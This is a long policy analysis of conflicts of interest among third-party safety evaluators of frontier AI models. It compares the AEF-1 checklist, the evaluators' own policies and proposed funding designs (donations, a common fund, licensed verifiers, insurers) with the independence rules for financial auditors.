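Bak-Coleman's examples include two people who worked for OpenAI and later helped evaluate it. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote Transluce's report on mental health, which evaluated GPT-4o. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not list his former job. Nothing suggests that either man's work was biased, and both probably brought useful knowledge of OpenAI,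 but readers would still want to know about these ties.

The third example comes from METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment because the evaluator did not work there. The checklist's employment question did not cover this conflict, but METR disclosed it in the same report, which is how Bak-Coleman learned of it.

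METR deserves credit for disclosing the conflict, but disclosure was a weak remedy. The assessment team was equivalent to only two and a half full-time staff, so one person may have influenced the work considerably. The conflict was also with a possible future employer, which is the more dangerous kind. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report make it hard for readers to check whether the evaluator's job prospects affected the analysis, though the report's uncomfortable conclusion is some evidence that they did not.

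Accountants handle job negotiations more strictly. Under IESBA's code, members of an audit team must tell their firm when they start negotiating for a job with the client. American professional rules also require the firm to take them off the audit. This causes the firm some inconvenience but doesn't stop anyone from changing jobs. Losing a member would disrupt an evaluation team of three more than an accounting firm with thousands of staff, but METR could at least have somebody else review the person's work.

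The general clause in section 2.4 could be read to cover all three examples, because a recent employer or a likely future one is a potential conflict relevant to the evaluation. Bak-Coleman claims only that no specific question in the checklist would catch such cases. That matters because people filling in a form tend to answer only the specific questions on it. The forum could fix most of the problem by adding two questions, one about the past few years and one about job offers.

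### Competitors, relatives and friends

Section 2.2 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't bar that developer's rivals from doing so. As Bak-Coleman points out, OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic without violating the clause. The evaluator would have to disclose OpenAI's equity stake, but could still call its evaluation independent.

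The text supports Bak-Coleman here, and other rules show that the gap was avoidable. Article 31 of the EU's AI Act requires independence from competitors too, and the forum objects in its own letter to ownership by any frontier AI company. Bak-Coleman also cites the joint rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology. Under those rules, someone with a tie to the maker of a competing drug or device may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

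Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which works inside OpenAI and counts Anthropic among its investors. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1. He notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Since Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who know about the investment, the harm to outside readers is probably small. The harm would be larger if a rival's subsidiary published a damning safety report and newspapers described the report as independent.

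Conflicts of interest involving relatives are harder to write rules about. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical man who co-founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an organisation that evaluates the company. His sister then offers him a job at the company. On Bak-Coleman's reading, no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would expose any of this.

AEF-1's list of spouses, partners and dependants is close to the SEC's list for investments by an auditor's immediate family, so its coverage of relatives' shareholdings isn't unusually lax. But the SEC uses a wider list for relatives' jobs, which also includes parents, adult children and siblings. An auditor whose sister oversaw a client's finances could not work on that client's audit. AI evaluation standards could easily include a similar rule, such as a check on whether a close relative of the evaluator leads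 the team that built the model.

Close personal relationships can also compromise an audit. In 2016 EY paid $9.3 million to settle SEC charges over two audit partners who had become too close to executives at their clients, in one case romantically. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself from Anthropic if accountants' rules applied to it. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

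This is plausible for particular people but goes too far for the whole organisation. Accountants' rules on personal ties mostly disqualify individuals or require a firm to change the team, and many auditors share a city, a university and some friends with their clients. METR, however, has few people to choose from. If many people in a small field know each other socially, an evaluator may struggle to assemble a team that a sceptical outsider would trust.

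### The next invitation

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot address future access. His hypothetical evaluator fears that anything short of a glowing report would mean no job and no further evaluations. METR or Transluce could complete the checklist truthfully and still depend on the developer for the next assessment.

He is right, and adding questions wouldn't help, because the pressure comes from the developer's freedom to choose its evaluators, and disclosure can't remove it. The EU's Code of Practice does slightly better. A developer that has published its selection criteria, and must admit enough evaluators who meet them, would find it harder to drop one without an explanation. The Code's ban on retaliation also helps, though not inviting an evaluator back may not count as retaliation.

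Financial auditors face the same pressure, but a US public company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements. The departing auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. No AI developer has to announce that it has stopped working with an evaluator. A similar rule would be easy to follow and would discourage developers from dismissing an evaluator for a harsh report.

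It is too early to judge the forum's response, because Bak-Coleman's second post appeared two days ago. The forum's members could fairly answer that AEF-1 describes itself as a set of minimum conditions and that a small nonprofit can follow it without a legal department, but even minimum conditions should cover a job offer from the company under evaluation.

### Evaluators' own policies

Section 2.3 leaves the details to each evaluator, so evaluators' own policies matter as much as the standard. METR summarises its policy as reducing conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing in its reports any that remain. This general promise covers discussions about jobs, which AEF-1's employment question does not, and METR evidently acted on it. The weakness is that METR decides which conflicts have been dealt with and so need no disclosure.

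Transluce's more specific policy requires staff, board members and contractors to report potential conflicts when they carry out or oversee an evaluation meant to provide public accountability. Transluce may then give their work extra scrutiny or recuse them. It must recuse anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse, partner or dependant. Like AEF-1, the policy has no look-back period and doesn't mention job offers, so how it treats past ties and job offers would depend on what staff choose to report and how their managers judge it.

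The policy also lets Transluce sell products to a developer whose models it evaluates, as long as it discloses the revenue. The open letter, which Transluce's chief executive signed in a personal capacity, would bar embedded evaluators from making such sales if they were significant. Transluce made none in 2025, so the policy and the letter have not yet conflicted in practice. But developers might well want its software, and changing the policy now would be easier than giving up a large customer later.

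Developers have their own definitions of independence. Anthropic's rules out operational as well as financial dependence, which is close to the wording of the EU's Code. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on September 30, describes many of its principles as building on established practice for independent audits in other high-stakes industries. It calls the principles a minimal starting point.

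### AI rules and accountants' rules compared

The law limits which services financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit, how much of their income can come from those companies, and which jobs they can take there, although no single jurisdiction is strictest on all three. In AI, strict bans on selling other services apply to notified bodies and certifiers, which don't assess the safety of the most capable models. Evaluators who assess those models have mostly promised to disclose conflicts of interest.

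| Rule | Other services for the same client | Income from one client | Past and future jobs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rules for financial auditors | Many banned | No general cap; contingent fees banned | Waiting periods; staff in job talks leave the audit | Binding |
| EU rules for financial auditors | More banned, including most tax work | 70% cap on other fees; 15% test for dependence | Waiting periods for senior auditors | Binding |
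| AI Act, notified bodies | Consultancy and design of high-risk systems banned | No cap | No set period | Binding since August 2025; excludes general-purpose models |
| EU Code of Practice | No list of banned services | No financial dependence, but no percentage | No set period | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| Local Law 144 | Work on the audited tool banned | No cap; financial interests banned | No job with the employer or vendor during the audit | Binding; enforced since July 2023 |
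| California's SB 53 | No ban; developer reports evaluators' involvement | No cap | None | Binding since January 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 with 17021-1 | Management system consultancy banned for everyone | No cap; certifier must examine its income | Two years after advising the client | Voluntary; checked through accreditation |
| AEF-1 | Disclosure of relevant conflicts | No financial control by the developer | Checklist covers current jobs only | Voluntary since December 2025 |
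| Open letter | No other significant business | No contingent payment; secure funding | Not mentioned | Appeal to developers, September 2026 |
| Transluce's policy | Allowed if disclosed | No cap; yearly disclosure of developers' share | Current employees of the developer recused | Self-imposed |

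## Can the expertise be kept without the conflict?

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of the most capable AI models. At the time, METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. A regulator that disqualified everyone who had worked for a developer, owned shares in one or hoped for a contract with one might have almost no evaluators left. Most proposals therefore try to keep these people and change who chooses them, who pays them or who checks their work.

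### Separate teams in one vendor

A vendor could keep selling both training data and evaluations but assign them to separate teams that don't share files, managers or bonuses, much as Britain's largest accounting firms now separate auditing from consulting. This might stop leaks between the teams, but the same owners would still profit from both businesses. The SEC raised this objection when rating agencies proposed something similar. The vendor would also decide for itself whether the separation works, unless an outsider inspects it.

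Separation also wastes some of the expertise. If a vendor has four specialists in computer break-ins and two of them wrote the developer's training tasks, only the other two can evaluate the model. The barrier between the two pairs stops the evaluators from asking where the tasks were weak, which may be the vendor's most useful knowledge.

It would be better if the two people who wrote the tasks answered an outside evaluator's questions and the evaluator signed the report. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who recently left a developer could work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical job, under a lead auditor without such ties. They acknowledge that the lead auditor could be a front for the subcontractor. But a lead auditor who has to sign the findings has a reason to understand them.

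### Does disclosure help?

Disclosure is popular partly because it doesn't require evaluators to give up customers or leave the field. Epoch AI discloses in *Our funding* that most of its money comes from grants and donations, but that it also has contracts with AI companies such as Google and with a British government department. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models' safeguards, charges developers for its services because, according to *We are committed to transparency*, it doesn't want to subsidise private companies. This is a fair objection to evaluators working for free, since their donors are in effect paying for a service to some very rich companies.

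Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, used jars of coins to test whether people discount advice enough when the adviser's conflict of interest is disclosed. Volunteers estimated the value of each jar after a brief look from a distance, with advice from other volunteers who had examined it closely. Advisers who earned more if the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more if the estimate was high suggested about $20 when the estimators weren't told of this incentive, and about $24 when they were. Estimators who were told did discount the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than those who weren't told.

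The advisers may have exaggerated more after disclosure because they expected listeners to discount their advice, or because they felt it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned. The second explanation is more worrying for evaluators, because disclosure could make them feel entitled to be biased. The result may not apply to them, though, because giving advice about coins in a jar is very different from writing a safety report, and evaluators have reputations to protect.

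Disclosure seems more useful when people can still refuse the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found in *Nothing to Declare* that advisers who had to disclose conflicts of interest were more likely to avoid them when they could. A vendor that had to print its training-data sales on the first page of every safety report might decide that the sales weren't worth it. An embedded evaluator can't avoid depending on the developer for access, so disclosing that dependence could have the harmful effect of disclosure without this benefit.

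### Donors instead of clients

METR and AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, refuse cash from developers and rely mainly on donations. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, and has about 35 employees, according to Gyges. AVERI wanted $13 million to employ 14 people for two years (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*), or about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, $71 million would cover METR's present staff for more than four years, so METR does not need any developer's goodwill to pay salaries.

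METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding collective that includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). The UK's AI Security Institute also funds METR, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR therefore gets some of its money from two public bodies that need good evaluations of AI, and the developers it evaluates do not pay it.

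Miles Brundage, lead author of the January 2026 paper on auditing, founded AVERI after seven years at OpenAI. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch that month. AVERI refuses cash from leading developers and their executives, but accepts credits to use models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Unlike METR, it also takes donations from developers' non-executive employees. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. No doubt many do, but an engineer with millions of dollars in company shares could lose as much from an unfavorable audit as an executive.

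#### The value of free credits

Gyges objects that tokens are worth cash, since they are the main product that developers sell. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of tokens that OpenAI paid for. Free tokens seem harmless when the evaluator uses them to examine the developer that supplied them, just as a company normally gives its auditors a room to work in. Tokens for an evaluator's other research are closer to a gift. METR could have bought the $400,000 of tokens with less than 1% of the money it had just raised. Its total use of free tokens may be much larger, but paying for the ones it uses in its own research would answer part of the objection.

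Donations also can't buy evaluators access, which they have to negotiate with the developer. MINT Research reported that METR's investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and that the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen during training.

#### Bak-Coleman's objection

Bak-Coleman argued on November 28, 2026 that evaluators can refuse developers' money and still be tied to the industry. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities create organisations that call themselves independent evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. His example is Page Hedley, who heads Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR.

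Gyges traces one such chain of funding. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, paid for a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That programme provided $10 million of METR's recent funding. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

Bak-Coleman uses the test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less. He asks how people would feel about the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell. He expects defenders to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that many former employees have sold theirs. He answers that individual intentions matter less than the structure, because the public has to decide whether to trust the whole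 arrangement.

There are better replies than the ones he expected. A link between a donor and an evaluator matters only if losing the money would hurt the evaluator, and METR has many donors. Donors also can't easily avoid having stakes in developers. Brundage and colleagues note that many developers are in stock market indices, so nearly any foundation with a large endowment probably owns a little of them. The direction of the bias isn't obvious either, because some of these donors give because they think AI is dangerous and might prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one. METR has also kept publishing results unfavorable to developers. In March 2026 it reported several new weaknesses in Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and in October it did the same for OpenAI.

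These replies work better for independence in fact than for independence in appearance. A foundation whose wealth is mostly Anthropic shares is an awkward funder for Anthropic's evaluator, even if it never reads the reports. Bak-Coleman pointed out in December that AEF-1 does not require disclosure of donors' stakes in AI companies. Evaluators could fix this by naming their large donors, the amounts given and any large stakes those donors hold in developers, and by limiting how much they take from donors with such stakes.

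### A common fund that assigns evaluators

Donations are also unpredictable, and probably too small to fund regular audits of every developer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed a fund to which each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, this came to between $10 million and $50 million per company, or $50 million to $250 million from five developers. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period.

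The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse for the same job. It would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, using fees that developers opt into paying. Brundage has suggested a similar but simpler rule, that "auditees can pay but not select".

All of these resemble the scheme that made pollution audits in Gujarat more honest, but that scheme also had a second team repeat some of the measurements. Having a second team redo one evaluation in five would add roughly a fifth to an AI fund's budget. The fund would also have trouble assigning evaluators at random. If only one organisation can test a model's knowledge of virology properly, the developer can predict who its evaluator will be and start seeking that organisation's favour. The fund would still end the developer's control over the fee.

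Voluntary payment is the weakest part of the clearinghouse scheme. A developer couldn't dismiss its auditor, but it could leave the scheme. The clearinghouse would therefore depend on its members for money, as an evaluator depends on its clients, and might avoid assigning auditors who had upset them. A compulsory levy would prevent this.

Someone also has to run the fund. Koivula and Tlaie wanted the Frontier Model Forum to convene the founding members and provide the first money, which would give the developers' industry body a lot of influence over the early rules. An article in Lawfare recommends the model of FINRA, the American body through which financial firms regulate themselves under government supervision, and notes that the Forum lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. With all three, the Forum might be a reasonable choice to run a fund, although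 its members would still help write the rules for their own audits.

### Government evaluators

A government can hire the experts itself. It then chooses who evaluates a model and pays them from taxes, so the evaluators have nothing to sell to the developer. When Brundage and colleagues compiled their figures, the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while the American centre had far less.

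But governments have their own interests in the result, because they buy AI systems and want their country's developers to beat foreign ones. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made American agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. An official whose minister has just praised a developer may find it hard to report that its newest model is unsafe. Outsiders may not find out, because governments still publish little about their evaluations. Legislatures can question the evaluators, but few legislators could judge whether a test is good.

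Government teams also recruit from the same few hundred people as everyone else. They could oversee more evaluations with a small staff by leaving most of the first evaluations to private organisations and repeating a sample of them, as port inspectors do with ships.

### Licensed verifiers

American lawmakers have shown the most interest in independent verification organisations. The government would set a required level of safety and license private organisations to check whether AI systems meet it. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* presents this as a competitive market that developers would enter voluntarily, in return for a certificate that outsiders trust and more legal certainty. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, has also donated to AVERI.

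The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court without shielding them completely. Sources disagree on whether California's SB 813 passed. Stan reported in early September that it had and that the state would certify verifiers by 2028, while AI Frontiers wrote that it had failed.

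AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers, which would repeat the problem licensing is supposed to solve. It's difficult to see how licensed verifiers could be "fully independent from industry", as a handout on the Minnesota House of Representatives website describes them, if the industry hires them. Competition between verifiers is no reassurance. A developer in Connecticut would have five to choose from and could look for the most lenient, and competition among New York's garages led them to pass more dirty cars.

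If the government sets the standard, a company can't choose a lenient one for itself. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* makes this argument for a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, under which federal bodies would define acceptable risk instead of the company. But a verifier can still apply a strict standard leniently, by trying only easy attacks or accepting the developer's explanation of a failure.

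The threat of losing a licence would keep verifiers strict only if the state repeated enough of their tests to catch leniency, and a state consumer-protection department probably can't do that yet. A lenient certificate would also do more harm than an ordinary lenient report if it helped the developer defeat a lawsuit by someone its model had injured. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

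The objection is to how developers would hire verifiers, and lawmakers could address it while keeping licensing. A state could license five organisations and assign one to each developer.

### Insurers

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer has its own money at risk. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for claims of up to $500 million. The developer's own report implies a 1% chance of a full claim this year, which would cost the insurer $5 million on average. If the true chance is 2%, the average cost is $10 million. The insurer therefore has a good reason to hire an evaluator who will find the true chance, and no reason to want a flattering report.

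Koivula and Tlaie describe an early example of the idea. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the TÜV organisations, which now certify products including cars and medical devices.

Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous, and one explosion didn't cause others. AI is harder to insure in both respects. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers are excluding AI risks from their policies and lack data on the frequency and size of losses. It recommends a national database of AI incidents and a government backstop for catastrophic losses that hit many policies at once.

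The backstop might be necessary, but it would weaken the incentive that makes insurers attractive. An insurer that owes at most $500 million loses the same amount whether an attack does $500 million of damage or $50 billion. It has no financial reason to pay for tests that distinguish the two, though those tests matter most to everyone else. Insurers also compete for customers, and if claims are rare, one could use lenient evaluations to win business and collect premiums for years before a disaster exposed the leniency.

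Insurers can also have ties to evaluators. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialist AI insurer, writes standards for its customers and has donated to AVERI, which is working on standards for auditors. The January 2026 paper lists Rajiv Dattani among the company's staff, and according to Bak-Coleman he also sits on METR's board. Nothing suggests that this has affected METR's work, but an insurer that relied on METR's reports would need to disclose such a tie.

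Brundage and colleagues, who include Dattani and another author from the same insurer, think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. They decline to recommend any payment model because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

### Income caps against service bans

The same paper recommends that an audit firm avoid depending heavily on any one client and keep auditing strictly separate from other work such as consulting. These rules can work against each other. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that an evaluator could more easily stay under a limit on the share of its income from one client if it also did other work.

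Imagine an evaluator in a market of five AI developers. It audits all of them for $2 million each and does nothing else. Each developer supplies 20% of its income, so it breaks a 15% limit even though it has every client in the market. The other income it needs is

other income = audit fee × (1 / limit − number of clients)

If an evaluator earns $2 million from each of five developers, it needs about $3.3 million in other revenue to keep each developer's share of its total revenue within a 15% limit. A 10% limit requires $10 million, as much as the evaluator earns from all its audits. With only three of the five developers as clients, it would need $7.3 million for the 15% limit and $14 million for the 10% limit.

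Where the other income comes from matters a great deal, as the table shows.

| Other income | Each developer's share | 15% limit | Ban on other services to audit clients | Ban on other services to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | Broken | Met | Met |
| $5 million for testing tools, $1 million from each developer | 20% | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| $4 million for security advice to banks | 14% | Met | Met | Broken |
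| $4 million in donations | 14% | Met | Met | Met |

Selling tools to the five developers doesn't help, because each developer's share of the total stays the same. So the two rules conflict less than they seem to. A ban like the American one for auditors, which covers only audit clients, still lets the evaluator advise banks. Under a wider ban, like the one on consultancy by certification bodies, the evaluator would have to rely on donations alone or exceed the limit.

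Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI might need to be higher. If no client could provide more than 25% of an evaluator's income, an evaluator with five equal clients would be allowed but one with three would not. A new evaluator gets all its income from its first client, so any limit without a few years' grace would keep newcomers out. A common fund would avoid most of this difficulty, because no developer would be the evaluator's customer.

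### Matching the designs to the conflicts

None of the arrangements for choosing and paying evaluators deals with shared tests. MINT Research describes a partial remedy that AVERI tried in August 2026. AVERI ran unused test questions on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure part of a Google computer, where Google couldn't see the questions and AVERI couldn't see the model's files. The evaluator can therefore reuse the questions. But some of Google's code couldn't be inspected, the evidence that the machine was secure came from Google's own services, and nobody published a score. The method also can't improve poor questions.

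The table compares each design against the four combinations: the client chooses and pays the evaluator, the evaluator also provides other services, tests are shared, and the evaluator works for both the company and the regulator.

| Design | Who selects and who pays | Who checks the evaluator | Combination it addresses | Effect on the shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams | Developer does both | Mostly the vendor itself | Company and regulator, by limiting leaks | Splits a vendor's experts |
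| Disclosure | Developer does both | Readers | Other services, if it deters them | None |
| Donations | Evaluator and developer agree; donors pay | Readers and donors | Payment by the client, but not its control of access | Supports existing staff |
| Common fund | Fund selects; developers pay a levy | Fund, with repeat checks | Choice and payment by the client | Works poorly with one expert group per subject |
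| Government team | Government does both | Legislature | Choice and payment by the client; dependence on vendors | Competes for the same people |
| Licensed verifiers | Developer does both, in most proposals | Licensing authority | None of the four, unless the state assigns them | Could attract new firms |
| Insurers | Insurer does both, using premiums | Claims, eventually | Payment by the client, for insurable losses | Adds money and demand |
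| Secret tests on secure computers | Any of the above | Inspection of the code | Shared tests, by keeping them fresh | Needs people to write tests |

Even with a common fund, a vendor would still need to be barred from selling training data to the developer it is auditing. This would lose little expertise, because the vendor could still evaluate the other four developers.

The shortage is partly a lack of variety in expertise. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Developers can also outbid most evaluators for such people. Brundage proposes mixed teams drawn from accounting firms, security testers, safety nonprofits and universities. An accountant who doesn't know how to break a safeguard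 can still check whether a developer followed its own approval procedure, which leaves the scarce specialists free to test the safeguards.

Shares are another obstacle, because experts who have left a private company can't easily sell theirs. Brundage and colleagues would bar only the lead auditor from owning shares in the company under audit, and require everyone else to disclose theirs. This is looser than the rule for accountants, but a stricter one might exclude the only people who know where to look for problems.

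Demand for auditors will grow from January 1, 2028, when Illinois will start requiring leading developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent audit every year. If the strictest independence rules took effect on the same day, developers could truthfully say that no auditor was eligible. A staged rule would be more practical. It would start with looser conditions and set a fixed date for tightening them, as Uuk proposed for the European Commission's experts.
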